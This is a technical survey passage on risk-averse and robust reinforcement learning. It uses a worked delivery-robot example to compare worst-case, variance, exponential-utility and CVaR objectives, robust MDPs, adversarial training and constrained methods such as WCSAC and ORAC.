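$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} R(w)$$

Here $\Omega_\pi$ is the set of episodes that can occur under policy $\pi$, and $R(w)$ is the return of episode $w$. *Consideration of Risk in Reinforcement Learning* (Heger, 1994) gave a learning algorithm for this minimax criterion. García and Fernández reproduce Heger's example, which has three states and two policies. The first policy has an expected return of $311 + 2\gamma$ but can return as little as $44 + 2\gamma$, while the second always returns $310 + 2\gamma$. A learner that maximizes expected return picks the first policy, gaining one point on average but risking a return 266 points lower, whereas a minimax learner picks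 the second.

Heger's algorithm, $\hat{Q}$-learning, changes one step of ordinary Q-learning. Instead of moving its estimate part of the way towards each new result, it keeps the lowest result so far:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) \leftarrow \min\Bigl(\hat{Q}(s,a),\ r + \gamma \max_{a'} \hat{Q}(s',a')\Bigr)$$

The estimates start high and can only fall. Suppose the delivery robot starts with an estimate of 20 for each option and always takes the option with the highest estimate. After it tries each option once, its estimates will most likely be 10 for the short road, 6 for the long road and 1 for staying at the depot. It then takes the short road until it crashes there, which sets that estimate to 0 permanently. Next, it takes the long road until it crashes again, about 200 trips later on average, and after that it never leaves the depot.

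The crash probabilities affect how long this takes but not the result. Even if the long road's crash probability were one in a billion, the minimax criterion would still rate it below staying put. Mihatsch and Neuneier (2002), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, say the worst-case criterion is typically too restrictive. According to García and Fernández, Gaskett tested $\hat{Q}$-learning in 2003 on a simulated cliff with random movements and found it so pessimistic that it could do more harm than good.

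Gaskett proposed a compromise, β-pessimistic Q-learning, which moves each estimate towards

$$r + \gamma\Bigl[(1-\beta)\max_{a'} Q(s',a') + \beta \min_{a'} Q(s',a')\Bigr]$$

With β = 0.5, the learner was about as pessimistic as $\hat{Q}$-learning, but it sometimes reached the goal, which $\hat{Q}$-learning never did. The minimum in this formula is over the learner's next actions, not the possible outcomes of its current action, so the method protects only against the learner's later mistakes. The delivery robot has no later actions, so it would choose the short road for every value of β.

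Heger suggested softening the criterion differently, by ignoring the worst returns if their total probability is below a chosen level. At a level of 1%, the robot would ignore crashes on the long road, rate that road at 6, and take it. At a level of 10%, it would ignore crashes on the short road too.

### Variance

Another way to discourage bad surprises is to charge for unpredictability:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - k\,\mathrm{Var}_\pi(R), \qquad \mathrm{Var}(R) = \mathbb{E}[R^2] - \mathbb{E}[R]^2$$

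A learner can estimate the variance by tracking the averages of $R$ and $R^2$. For the robot, the variance is 4.75 on the short road, 0.18 on the long road and 0 at the depot. The long road is the best choice for any weight $k$ between about 0.77 and 27.7.

Variance measures distance from the average in both directions, so unusually high returns also count as risk. A road that normally returned 10 but returned 20 on one trip in 20 would have a variance of 4.75, the same as the short road. Variance is zero when a disaster is certain. If the town had a third road on which the robot always crashed, the return would always be 0, and the objective would rate that road at 0 for every $k$. The short road's rating is 9.5 − 4.75$k$, so for any $k$ above 2 the objective rates a certain crash higher than a 5% chance of one.

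Geibel and Wysotzki found this problem in the 6 × 6 grid world on which they tested their penalty method. The learner gets a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square and nothing for entering an error square. A policy that heads for the error squares as fast as possible did not have a higher variance than one that heads for the goals as fast as possible. The dangerous policy nearly always ends in an error, so its return is nearly always 0 and varies little. The worst-case criterion does not help either, because every policy in this grid world has the same worst outcome.

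Like variance, exponential utility and CVaR would fail in the tank-control task. A controller that holds the outflow on target gets the best possible return even if the tank overflows, so no objective based only on the return can penalize the overflow.

García and Fernández list further objections. Variance can understate rare but very severe losses. One learning method for this objective, by Sato and colleagues, assumes that returns follow a bell curve, but they usually don't. Finding the policy with the best balance of mean and variance is also NP-hard in general, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

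Maximizing the ratio of the expected return to its standard deviation, which investors also use, avoids having to choose $k$. In a portfolio experiment by Castro and colleagues, this objective produced a policy that almost never bought the risky asset. The delivery robot would similarly stay put. The ratio is 4.4 for the short road and 14.1 for the long road, but it grows without limit as the variance approaches 0.

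### Exponential utility

Exponential utility passes each return through an exponential function before averaging:

$$U_\theta(\pi) = \frac{1}{\theta}\log \mathbb{E}_\pi\bigl[e^{\theta R}\bigr]$$

A negative $\theta$ makes the objective risk-averse and a positive one makes it risk-seeking. García and Fernández are inconsistent about the sign. Their general definition of risk-sensitive objectives associates positive values with risk aversion, but their exponential utility formula, given above, penalizes variability only when the parameter is negative.

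With $\theta$ = −1, a crash contributes $e^0 = 1$ to the average inside the logarithm, and a completed short trip contributes $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005. Crashes are 5% of short trips but make up 99.9% of that average. The short road therefore scores 2.99, compared with 4.90 for the long road.

When $\theta$ is close to 0, the objective is approximately $\mathbb{E}[R] + \frac{\theta}{2}\mathrm{Var}(R)$, and García and Fernández criticize it for equating risk with variance. That criticism seems too harsh when $\theta$ is farther from 0. At $\theta = -1$, the approximation gives 7.13 for the short road and 5.88 for the long road, so it favors the short road, while the exact formula favors the long one. The exact formula also gives a guaranteed crash a value of 0, below the short road's 2.99, so it avoids the absurd preference for a guaranteed crash that penalizing variance produces.

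The robot chooses the long road when $\theta$ is between about −0.49 and −5.3. When $\theta$ is closer to zero, it takes the short road. Below about −5.3 it stays put, because the objective approaches the worst-case criterion as $\theta$ becomes more negative. These thresholds depend on the units of reward, as they did for fixed penalties, so doubling every reward would halve them.

Discounting causes a stranger problem by making the best policy depend on the time as well as the state. The formula multiplies a reward $t$ steps into the episode by $\gamma^t$, which has the same effect as moving $\theta$ toward zero. With $\gamma$ = 0.99 and $\theta$ = −1, a robot that reached the fork between the two roads after 71 steps would behave as if $\theta$ were −0.49 and take the short road, but it would take the long road if it started at the fork.

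Mihatsch and Neuneier also point out that exponential utility has no obvious model-free learning algorithm. They instead modify the temporal-difference error, the gap between a new result and the current estimate. Their learner multiplies positive errors by $1-\kappa$ and negative errors by $1+\kappa$, where $\kappa$ lies between −1 and 1, so when $\kappa$ is positive, results below the estimate move it more than results above it do. With $\kappa$ = 0.9, the robot's estimates would settle at 5 for the short road and 5.48 for the long road. When Geibel and Wysotzki ran this learner on their tank, it kept the outflow at its target for every value of $\kappa$ they tried, because the return never fell below the learner's estimate.

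### Conditional value at risk

CVaR gives the designer a parameter that is easier to interpret, the fraction $\alpha$ of episodes that count as the bad ones. It builds on value at risk (VaR), the return at the boundary between the worst fraction $\alpha$ and the rest. VaR ignores how bad things are beyond the boundary. At $\alpha$ = 0.06, the short road's VaR is 10, as if it never caused a crash. CVaR averages over the whole tail and gives 1.67. It has two equivalent formulas:

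$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(R) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_0^\alpha \mathrm{VaR}_u(R)\,du = \max_{y}\left(y - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(0,\,y-R)\bigr]\right)$$

On the long road, the worst 5% of trips are the 0.5% that crash and another 4.5% that return 6, so their average return is 0.9 × 6 = 5.4. On the short road, all of the worst 5% are crashes. CVaR also equals the lowest expected return that an adversary could cause by multiplying the probability of any outcome by up to $1/\alpha$. For $\alpha$ = 0.05, the adversary can multiply by up to 20, which raises the crash probability to 10% on the long road and 100% on the short road. This links CVaR to objectives based on the worst-case model of the world.

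The robot takes the long road for any $\alpha$ between 0.6% and 11.75%. The best policy under the 2% crash limit mixed the two roads, but randomizing never helps here because the CVaR of a mixture is never higher than the weighted average of the CVaRs of its parts. Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) use this fact in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*.

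### Why CVaR resists step-by-step planning

Ordinary reinforcement learning relies on dynamic programming, which solves a long task backwards by finding the best action in the last state, then in the state before it, and so on. This works for expected return because the action that is best once the robot reaches a state is also the best one to choose for that state when planning from the start. CVaR lacks this property, a problem known as time inconsistency.

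Suppose that nine trips in ten are routine deliveries with a return of 8 and no danger, and that the robot meets the fork between the short and long roads only on the tenth. Before setting out, it chooses the plan with the highest average return over the worst 5% of all trips. If it plans to take the short road at the fork, that 5% consists of crashes (0.5% of all trips) and routine trips (4.5%), so the CVaR is 7.2. If it plans to take the long road, nearly all of the worst 5% are long trips that return 6, and the CVaR is 5.94. The robot therefore plans to take the short road. But if it reaches the fork and recalculates with the same $\alpha$, the CVaR is 0 for the short road and 5.4 for the long road, so it switches to the long road.

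A correct method, which Bäuerle and Ott published in 2011, uses the formula with the maximum over $y$. For a fixed target $y$, the best policy has the smallest average shortfall below $y$, and ordinary dynamic programming can optimize an average. The method includes the reward collected so far in the state and gives a single reward at the end of the episode, equal to minus the shortfall. An outer search then finds the best $y$, which is 8 in the example. With that target, the average shortfall at the fork is 0.4 on the short road and 2.03 on the long road, so the robot keeps to its plan.

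The drawback is that the reward collected so far can be any real number, so even a task with a few states becomes one with infinitely many. In 2015, Chow and colleagues proposed adding the current risk level to the state instead, which is easier to divide into a grid because it lies between 0 and 1. Their method relies on the fact that the CVaR of a fixed policy is a weighted average of CVaRs in the next states, each at its own risk level, with the weights chosen to minimize the result. Their planner picks the best action for each state and risk level. Several later papers built on the method.

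Hau and colleagues showed that the method of Chow and colleagues can give the wrong answer however fine the grid is. In their counterexample, $\alpha$ is 0.5 and an episode starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, the learner can choose a certain reward of 0 or a gamble that gives −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6. In the second, the reward is always 10. The worst half of episodes averages −14 if the learner gambles and 0 if it takes the certain reward. No policy can do better than 0, but the method gives a value of 4.

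The error comes from the order of the choices. A real policy has to commit to an action before anyone knows what share of the worst half will come from the first state. The planner instead picks an action for each possible share. If the share is 40%, it plays safe, for an expected value of 6. If the share is 100%, it gambles, for an expected value of 40. The least favorable share is then 60%, which gives 4, but no actual policy can both play safe and gamble in the same situation.

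Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, proved that the method's value for a policy that depends on the risk level is never below that policy's true CVaR. Any error therefore makes the policy look safer than it is, which is the more harmful kind of error in a safety application. They also constructed an MDP in which no single policy of this type is optimal for every initial risk level. They recommend training a separate policy for each risk level the designer cares about.

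Hau and colleagues proved that a similar decomposition does find the best policy for VaR. This works because the VaR formula takes a maximum over risk levels, where the CVaR formula takes a minimum, and the maximizations over risk levels and policies can be done in either order.

### Learning only from the worst episodes

Most deep learning methods for CVaR skip dynamic programming and use policy gradients, which adjust the policy directly from sampled episodes. The standard method runs $N$ episodes, finds the return $\hat{q}$ at the boundary of the worst $\alpha N$, and changes the policy in the direction

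$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i\,:\,R_i \le \hat{q}} (R_i - \hat{q}) \sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_{i,t}\mid s_{i,t})$$

This makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each return fell below the boundary. With $\alpha$ = 0.05, the learner discards 95% of its data. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2022) describes a second problem, called blindness to success. If a good strategy shows up only in episodes with high returns, the learner throws away every example of it.

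They demonstrate this in a maze where reaching the goal earns 16 points and each step subtracts one point, up to a total of 32. The shortest path crosses a zone that has a guard in 20% of episodes, and the guard takes away 32 points on average. The shortest path has the highest expected return, but a longer path has the best CVaR. In a typical early batch, the worst 5% of episodes are those that met the guard or never reached the goal, so the learner never trains on episodes where the long path succeeds.

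Learning can even stop completely. Suppose the delivery robot splits its trips evenly between the two roads and $\alpha$ is 0.02. It crashes on 2.75% of trips, so the worst 2% are all crashes, each with the boundary return of 0. Every term $R_i - \hat{q}$ is then 0 and the policy doesn't change, even though always taking the long road would raise the CVaR from 0 to 4.5. In practice the robot would still learn, because about one in seven batches of 400 trips has, by chance, fewer than eight crashes and produces a useful update.

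Greenberg and colleagues prove that a learner is unlikely to escape the flat part of the return distribution by chance when that part is much wider than $\alpha$. If a fraction $b$ of episodes share the lowest return, the probability of escaping within $n$ updates is at most $n e^{-2N(b-\alpha)^2}$, where $N$ is the number of episodes per batch. With $\alpha = 0.05$, $b = 0.25$ and $N = 400$, this probability is below one in ten million even after a million updates. In their maze, 90% of one standard learner's episodes had the same low return.

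The CeSoR algorithm starts with $\alpha$ = 1, so that the policy learns from every episode, and gradually lowers $\alpha$ to the target. A separate sampler makes difficult conditions, such as a guard in the maze or a dangerous hour for driving, more common during training. On the three benchmarks tested, CeSoR learned faster than the standard method and had better average returns and CVaRs. It requires a simulator or a data collection process whose conditions the designer can control.

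Other methods try to use all of the data without such control. *A Simple Mixture Policy Parameterization for Improving Sample Efficiency of CVaR Optimization* (2024) combines an ordinary policy with an adjustable part, assuming that a task requires caution only in some states. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, note that this works mainly when the cautious and ordinary actions are the same in most states.

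Return capping, a 2025 method by Mead and colleagues, replaces each return $R$ with the smaller of $R$ and a cap, so exceptionally good episodes earn nothing extra. The right cap is the VaR of the best policy. For the robot at $\alpha$ = 0.05 this is 6, and the average capped return is 5.7 on the short road and 5.97 on the long road. An ordinary learner would then choose the long road and learn from every trip. But the designer doesn't know the right cap in advance, and even a cap of 6.3 would make the robot choose the short road.

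Luo and Delage's method uses the fact that CVaR is the average of the VaRs at all levels below $\alpha$. They maximize a weighted sum of the usual CVaR estimate and this average. Both terms equal CVaR, so the objective doesn't change, but VaR can be learned step by step from all of the data. They report that the method substantially improves on the standard CVaR gradient and consistently outperforms the other methods they tried. However, their policies use only the current state, and the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the history too.

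### Limiting the cost of the worst episodes

Applying CVaR to the cost instead of the return also covers failures that the return doesn't reflect. The limit then applies to the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes, so many harmless episodes can no longer offset a few terrible ones.

A CVaR limit adds nothing for the delivery robot, whose cost is either 0 or 1. If its crash probability is $p$, the average cost over the worst 5% of trips is $p/0.05$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting that average to 0.4 is the same as limiting $p$ to 2%. A CVaR limit matters when some failures cost much more than others, or when costs can add up within an episode.

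Enforcing the limit requires an estimate of the distribution of costs, not only the average. Distributional reinforcement learning trains a critic, the network that predicts future returns or costs, to output many quantiles instead of one expected value. For the 95% quantile, the training loss penalizes an estimate that is too low 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, which moves the estimate to a value that about 95% of outcomes fall below. An early algorithm of this type estimated the distribution of returns, but García and Fernández reported in 2015 that it had been shown to work only on a problem with 14 states.

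Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic (WCSAC), by Yang and colleagues, trains a critic of this kind on the cost. It averages the highest quantiles to get the CVaR, which replaces the average cost in the multiplier update. The critic predicts only the cost still to come and uses the same $\alpha$ in every state. The method therefore recalculates its risk in each state, like the robot that abandoned its plan, and doesn't exactly solve the CVaR problem for the whole episode.

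McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that WCSAC can also be too cautious to learn. In their version of the guarded maze, the short path costs 2 without a guard and 20 with one, the long path always costs 4, and the limit is 5. With a guard in 15% of episodes, the short path costs 4.7 on average, so it satisfies a limit on expected cost but not one on the worst 5% of episodes, which cost 20. In this setting, SAC with an ordinary multiplier took the short path in all ten training runs, while WCSAC found the long path in six of ten. When the guard appeared in 10% of episodes, WCSAC found the long path in only three of ten runs. In its failed runs, it did not reach the goal by either path.

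Their remedy, ORAC, explores with a more optimistic policy than the one it is training. It trains several critics and treats disagreement between them as a sign of missing knowledge. Where they disagree, ORAC assumes a higher reward and a lower cost than their average prediction and shifts its exploratory actions accordingly. It found the long path in all ten runs with the 15% guard and in eight of ten with the 10% guard. The researchers had added a small bonus in one corner of the maze to draw learners towards the long path, because early versions got stuck without exploring it enough.

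They also tested the methods on two Safety Gymnasium tasks with a cost limit of 10. The fraction after each method name is the value of $\alpha$ used in training.

| Task and method | Reward | Average cost | Cost, worst half | Cost, worst quarter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, SAC-Lagrangian | 35.1 | 15.5 | 25.4 | 31.0 |
| Goal, WCSAC 0.5 | 33.8 | 5.0 | 8.7 | 11.9 |
| Goal, ORAC 0.5 | 34.2 | 4.9 | 8.9 | 12.4 |
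| Goal, WCSAC 0.25 | 32.1 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.6 |
| Goal, ORAC 0.25 | 32.8 | 3.9 | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Button, SAC-Lagrangian | 14.6 | 19.7 | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| Button, WCSAC 0.5 | 14.2 | 6.7 | 11.9 | 16.5 |
| Button, ORAC 0.5 | 13.9 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 13.2 |
| Button, WCSAC 0.25 | 10.1 | 4.7 | 8.3 | 11.4 |
| Button, ORAC 0.25 | 11.2 | 4.7 | 8.7 | 12.7 |

Both CVaR methods cut the cost of the worst episodes by more than half and lost little reward on Goal. Part of that gain may not come from CVaR, because SAC-Lagrangian exceeded even the average-cost limit it was supposed to meet. ORAC's advantage over WCSAC is small. On Goal, its cost in the worst quarter of episodes was 0.6 lower, but the standard deviations were 2.9 for ORAC and 5.4 for WCSAC. On Button, neither method met the limit for the worst quarter. McCarthy and colleagues evaluated each trained policy on 100 episodes, so the worst-quarter figure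 is based on 25 episodes and would be based on only five at $\alpha$ = 0.05.

Caution reduced reward much more in CityLearn, a simulation in which the learner controls a building's temperature through random power outages. The cost was the deviation from a comfortable temperature, with a limit of 720 per simulated month and $\alpha$ = 0.05. SAC-Lagrangian had a cost of 861 in the worst 5% of episodes and a reward of −606. ORAC lowered that cost to 703 and WCSAC to 700, but their rewards fell to −1,299 and −1,418. The learner cannot prevent outages, only prepare for them by storing energy. With ORAC, the building was outside the comfort range in 65% of outage steps, compared with 73% for SAC-Lagrangian.

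## Objectives that guard against a wrong or changed model of the world

CVaR and the other risk measures give more weight to bad outcomes, but they take the probabilities of those outcomes from training. If the long road's crash probability rises from 0.005 to 0.03 after the delivery robot has finished learning, the figures used to choose its policy are out of date. Convergence shows only that a policy suits the training conditions. A designer who expects conditions to differ after training can instead optimize the policy for the least favorable of several models of the world.

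### Constrained policies under new conditions

In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) measured how much safety a constrained policy loses when conditions change. They used a diabetes simulator in which the policy recommends insulin doses and meals. For each combination of diabetes type and age group, they trained eight constrained algorithms on a single simulated patient, then tested the policies on patients who differed in traits the policy cannot observe, such as insulin sensitivity. A policy was supposed to keep blood glucose in the target range more than 80% of the time and a clinical risk index below 5.

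| Algorithm | Time in range, training patient | Time in range, new patients | Risk index, training patient | Risk index, new patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 87.3% | 76.7% | 4.09 | 5.72 |
| CUP | 89.4% | 77.7% | 3.27 | 5.88 |
| FOCOPS | 88.1% | 75.4% | 3.50 | 6.27 |
| CRPO | 84.9% | 74.5% | 4.12 | 6.14 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 85.3% | 75.2% | 4.07 | 6.23 |
| RCPO | 83.0% | 74.1% | 4.70 | 6.40 |
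| TRPO-Lagrangian | 82.8% | 74.4% | 4.80 | 6.60 |
| PCPO | 36.7% | 38.8% | 20.34 | 19.97 |

Seven of the eight algorithms met both targets on the training patients, but none met either target on the new ones. PCPO never learned the task, so its slight improvement means little. The test is harsh because a policy trained on only one patient cannot learn how patients vary. The test also lengthened episodes from one simulated day to seven, so some of the decline may come from errors that build up over a week.

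A policy can also fail when the world stays the same and only the policy's sensor readings change. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, trained simulated robots with PPO-Lagrangian and PID control, then slightly altered each observation before the policy received it. In one task, a car earns reward for driving fast but incurs a cost for exceeding a speed limit or leaving its lane. Its average cost per episode was 0.16 without an attack and 184 when an attack changed each reading by at most 0.05.

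That attack chose the readings that would lead the policy to earn the most reward. This can make the policy unsafe, because any policy that earns more reward than the best safe policy must break the cost limit. The car's reward rose from 561 to 625 under the attack, so an operator who monitored only reward would have seen an improvement. An older attack, which tries to change the policy's actions as much as possible, reduced reward but did much less damage to safety, perhaps because a robot that performs badly often stays away from the dangerous areas.

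Liu and colleagues also prove that, if the class of policies is flexible enough and the limit rules out some policies with higher reward, the best allowed policy has an expected cost exactly at the limit. This leaves no margin for error. For example, any increase in either road's crash rate puts the delivery robot's 2% policy over the limit.

### The robust Markov decision process

A robust MDP replaces the single set of transition probabilities with an uncertainty set $\mathcal{U}$, which contains every model the designer wants to guard against. The objective is the expected return under the least favorable of them:

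$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right]$$

A robust objective is less extreme than Heger's criterion, which scores a policy by its worst single episode. A crash that has a one-in-a-billion chance in every model in the set hardly affects the robust objective.

The difficulty is finding the worst model. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Subgradient Dominance in Robust MDPs*, point out that for an arbitrary uncertainty set, even estimating the worst-case value of one given policy is NP-hard. The usual way out, which they credit to Iyengar and to Nilim and El Ghaoui, is an independence assumption called rectangularity. The designer specifies a separate set $\mathcal{U}_{s,a}$ of possible transition probabilities for each state and action, and assumes that any combination of them can occur. The worst case then splits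 into many small problems, and dynamic programming works again. The robust Bellman update is

$$V(s) \leftarrow \max_a\ \min_{P \in \mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\left[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s')\,V(s')\right]$$

The robust update adds a minimum to the ordinary update. The planner finds the least favorable transition probabilities in the set for each action, then picks the action with the best worst-case result. If the set gives a range for each probability, the minimum is easy to compute, because the planner shifts as much probability as the ranges allow to the next states with the lowest values. Repeating the update leads to the optimal robust values.

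For example, suppose the long road is divided into ten stretches, each with a crash probability between 0.0005 in normal conditions and 0.003 on ice. The robust update works backwards from the delivery's value of 6, multiplying by 0.997 at every stretch. This gives the whole road a value of 5.82, with a crash probability of about 3%.

This calculation assumes that all ten stretches can be icy at once. If ice never covers more than one stretch, the true worst-case crash probability is about 0.75%, a quarter of the robust figure. Rectangularity makes the problem solvable by including combinations that may never happen, so the policy has to guard against those too. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers several alternatives, including a "Lightning Does Not Strike Twice" set.

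A milder assumption, s-rectangularity, keeps the states independent but links the actions within each state. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good state with probability $p$ and another with probability $1-p$. Suppose $p$ could be anything from 0 to 1. *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for $L_\infty$ Robust MDPs* (2026) describes the stronger assumption as letting the worst case depend on the action already taken. Both actions may then always lead to the bad state. Under the milder assumption, $p$ must be the same for both actions, so a policy that chooses between them with a fair coin reaches the good state half the time.

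The shape of each set also affects how hard the problem is to solve. *On the Complexity of Discounted Robust MDPs with $L_p$ Uncertainty Sets* (2026) gives efficient algorithms for sets that limit either the total change in the probabilities or the largest single change, but proves hardness results for some sets defined by measures in between.

Gradient methods can fail to find the best robust policy when the uncertainty set is not rectangular, although several papers claimed that they find it for any reasonable set. Kitamura and colleagues show this with an example that has three states and two possible models. Gradient descent can get stuck at a policy with a worst-case cost of 0.505 because every small change makes it worse, even though the best policy has a worst-case cost of at most 0.1. They also prove that finding a nearly optimal policy can be NP-hard when the set is a finite list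 of models, even though it is then easy to evaluate a policy by checking it against each model.

### The delivery robot with uncertain crash rates

Suppose the owner now thinks that the crash probability could be as high as 0.10 on the short road and 0.03 on the long road. Maximizing worst-case return alone does not make the robot safer, because under every model the objective counts a crash only as a lost delivery. In the worst case, the short road is still worth 9 and the long road 5.82, so the robot takes the short road and may crash on one trip in ten.

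The owner also has to apply the 2% crash limit to the worst model. These are the results for three policies:

| Policy | Crash rate, usual | Crash rate, worst | Return, usual | Return, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short road 1/3, long road 2/3 | 2.0% | 5.3% | 7.15 | 6.88 |
| Always the long road | 0.5% | 3.0% | 5.97 | 5.82 |
| Long road 2/3, staying put 1/3 | 0.33% | 2.0% | 4.31 | 4.21 |

The policy optimal for the usual rates could crash on 5.3% of trips. Even always taking the long road exceeds the limit in the worst case. The best robust policy takes the long road on two thirds of trips and stays at the depot for the rest. If the usual rates are right, this caution lowers the return by 2.84 points per trip, or about 40%, and the robot uses only a sixth of its allowed risk.

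The size of the set determines how much the robot gives up. The owner can choose that size from test data. After 99 trips on the long road without a crash, the owner can say with 95% confidence that its crash probability is at most 3%, and 29 such trips on the short road give a bound of 10%. Another 50 trips without a crash would lower the long road's bound to 2%. The robot could then take the long road every time, which would raise its worst-case return from 4.21 to 5.88, a far larger gain than a better algorithm would give here.

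However, a set built this way covers only the error that comes from having few measurements. If the owner ran all the tests in June, the bound doesn't account for ice in January. To cover January, the owner has to judge which conditions are possible, which more June data can't show. A set that is too small doesn't protect against the change that actually happens, but one that is too large makes the robot overly cautious. For example, a set that allows a crash probability of 0.2 on both roads would keep the robot at the depot on nine trips out of ten.

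### Adversarial training

Computing the inner minimum exactly is usually impractical with a neural network and many states. Adversarial training approximates it by training a second learner, the adversary, to make the policy do badly. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the robust objective as a zero-sum game between the two, an idea it credits partly to a 2017 paper by Pinto and colleagues. Training alternates between improving the policy against the current adversary and improving the adversary against the current policy.

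A simpler method, domain randomization, draws a model at random for each training episode. This limits the average crash rate across models, but the rate in the worst model can be higher. If the robot's crash rates varied evenly between their usual and worst values, the best policy with an average crash rate of 2% would take the long road on about 96% of trips and the short road on the rest. In the worst model, that policy would crash on 3.3% of trips.

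Liu and colleagues used adversarial training to defend their robots against altered observations. In each round, they ran the policy on such observations, updated the policy and the multiplier as in PPO-Lagrangian, and then updated the attack. They gradually allowed larger alterations, because a strong attack early in training can stop the learner from exploring. The table compares ordinary training with training against the reward-maximizing attack.

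| Task | Reward, ordinary | Cost under attack, ordinary | Reward, adversarial | Cost under attack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, run | 561 | 184.1 | 498 | 0.04 |
| Drone, run | 346 | 78.8 | 226 | 6.6 |
| Ant, run | 703 | 120.7 | 596 | 1.6 |
| Car, circle | 447 | 89.2 | 275 | 1.7 |
| Drone, circle | 707 | 20.0 | 358 | 2.4 |
| Ant, circle | 187 | 80.6 | 123 | 3.0 |

The rewards in the table are from episodes without an attack, so they show how much the protection reduces reward when nothing goes wrong. The loss ranges from 11% for the running car to 49% for the circling drone. Training with random noise instead of an adversary did not protect the running car at all, as its cost under attack was still 184.

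These results do not certify the policies against every alteration of the same size. In theory, the attack that maximizes cost is the worst possible, so a policy that stays within its limit under that attack is safe under all others. But the practical version of this attack did not find the worst case, since it raised the ordinary running ant's cost only to 65.6, while the reward-maximizing attack raised it to 120.7. A stronger attack than those used in training may therefore still push a policy over its limit. Liu and colleagues also warn that the method is expensive on real equipment and may be unstable in complex tasks.

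### Risk aversion as protection against model error

Some of the objectives in the previous section turn out to be robust objectives in another form. Osogami (2012), in *Robustness and risk-sensitivity in Markov decision processes*, showed that optimizing exponential utility is equivalent to optimizing for the worst model, with a penalty for how far that model departs from the original. For a negative $\theta$ and a distribution of outcomes $P$, the identity is

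$$\frac{1}{\theta}\log\mathbb{E}_P\bigl[e^{\theta R}\bigr] = \min_{Q}\left(\mathbb{E}_Q[R] + \frac{1}{|\theta|}\,D_{KL}(Q\,\|\,P)\right)$$

An imaginary adversary replaces $P$ with a worse distribution $Q$ and receives a penalty based on the KL divergence between them. A more negative $\theta$ reduces the penalty for the same change.

At $\theta = -1$, the adversary's best choice on the short road is to raise the crash probability from 5% to 99.9%. The expected return falls to almost 0 and the adversary's penalty is 2.99, so the total is 2.99. On the long road, it raises the crash probability from 0.5% to 67%. The expected return is then 1.98 and the penalty is 2.92, for a total of 4.90. These totals equal the two roads' exponential utilities. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning with Exponential Criteria* (2022) likewise proves that a policy trained with a negative parameter tolerates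 some error in the model.

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, treat the limit on CVaR's imaginary adversary as a budget for modeling errors over the whole episode. If the adversary makes a bad outcome ten times as likely on the first step, it has only a tenth of its original limit left for later steps. This shared budget violates the independence that rectangularity requires. It also explains why step-by-step planning for CVaR has to keep track of the current risk level.

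A risk-averse objective therefore also gives some protection against model error. But neither objective protects against an event that has probability zero in the original model, because multiplying zero by any factor gives zero and the KL penalty for making the event possible is infinite. For example, neither protects a robot against ice if it was trained in a simulator without ice, whereas a designer can include ice in an uncertainty set. According to *Soft Robust MDPs and Risk-Sensitive MDPs* (2023), researchers have established the equivalence for exponential utility in tasks of fixed length without discounting, and it is unclear whether exponential utility has a similar meaning outside that setting.

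### Why robustness and cost limits are hard to combine

A robust constrained MDP asks for the best worst-case return among policies whose worst-case cost is within the limit:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_P(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}} J_{C,P}(\pi) \le d$$

Adding a multiplier turns an ordinary CMDP, which has a single model, into an MDP with reward $r - \lambda c$. It does not do so here, because the model that minimizes return may differ from the model that maximizes cost, and then no single model gives both terms of the Lagrangian. In the two-road problem, though, the same model is worst for both, since a crash also lowers the return.

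They come apart if the robot also has to visit a workshop for brake checks. Suppose it earns 1 point for each step on the road and nothing for a step in the workshop, after which it returns to the road. It must spend at least 15% of its time, discounted at $\gamma$ = 0.9, in the workshop. At each step on the road it may ask for a slot, and the workshop accepts with an unknown probability between 0.5 and 1. If the robot asks with probability $x$, then

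$$\text{worst share of time on the road} = \frac{1}{1+0.9x}, \qquad \text{worst share in the workshop} = 1-\frac{1}{1+0.45x}$$

In the first worst case, the workshop accepts every request, and in the second it accepts only half. Under the best policy that meets the requirement, the robot asks with a probability of about 0.39 and spends at least 74% of its time on the road. But for every value of the multiplier, the Lagrangian is highest at $x$ = 0 or $x$ = 1. The robot either never asks, which violates the requirement, or always asks, which can reduce its time on the road to 53%. Adjusting the multiplier switches the robot between these two policies. The lowest bound that any multiplier gives is 77%, so the duality gap is about 3 percentage points.

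In *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved that such gaps exist, also using a problem with two states and one uncertain probability. Paternain and colleagues' proof that CMDPs have no gap relies on one policy matching the average state-action frequencies of two others. With several models, a policy that matches the average in one may not match it in another.

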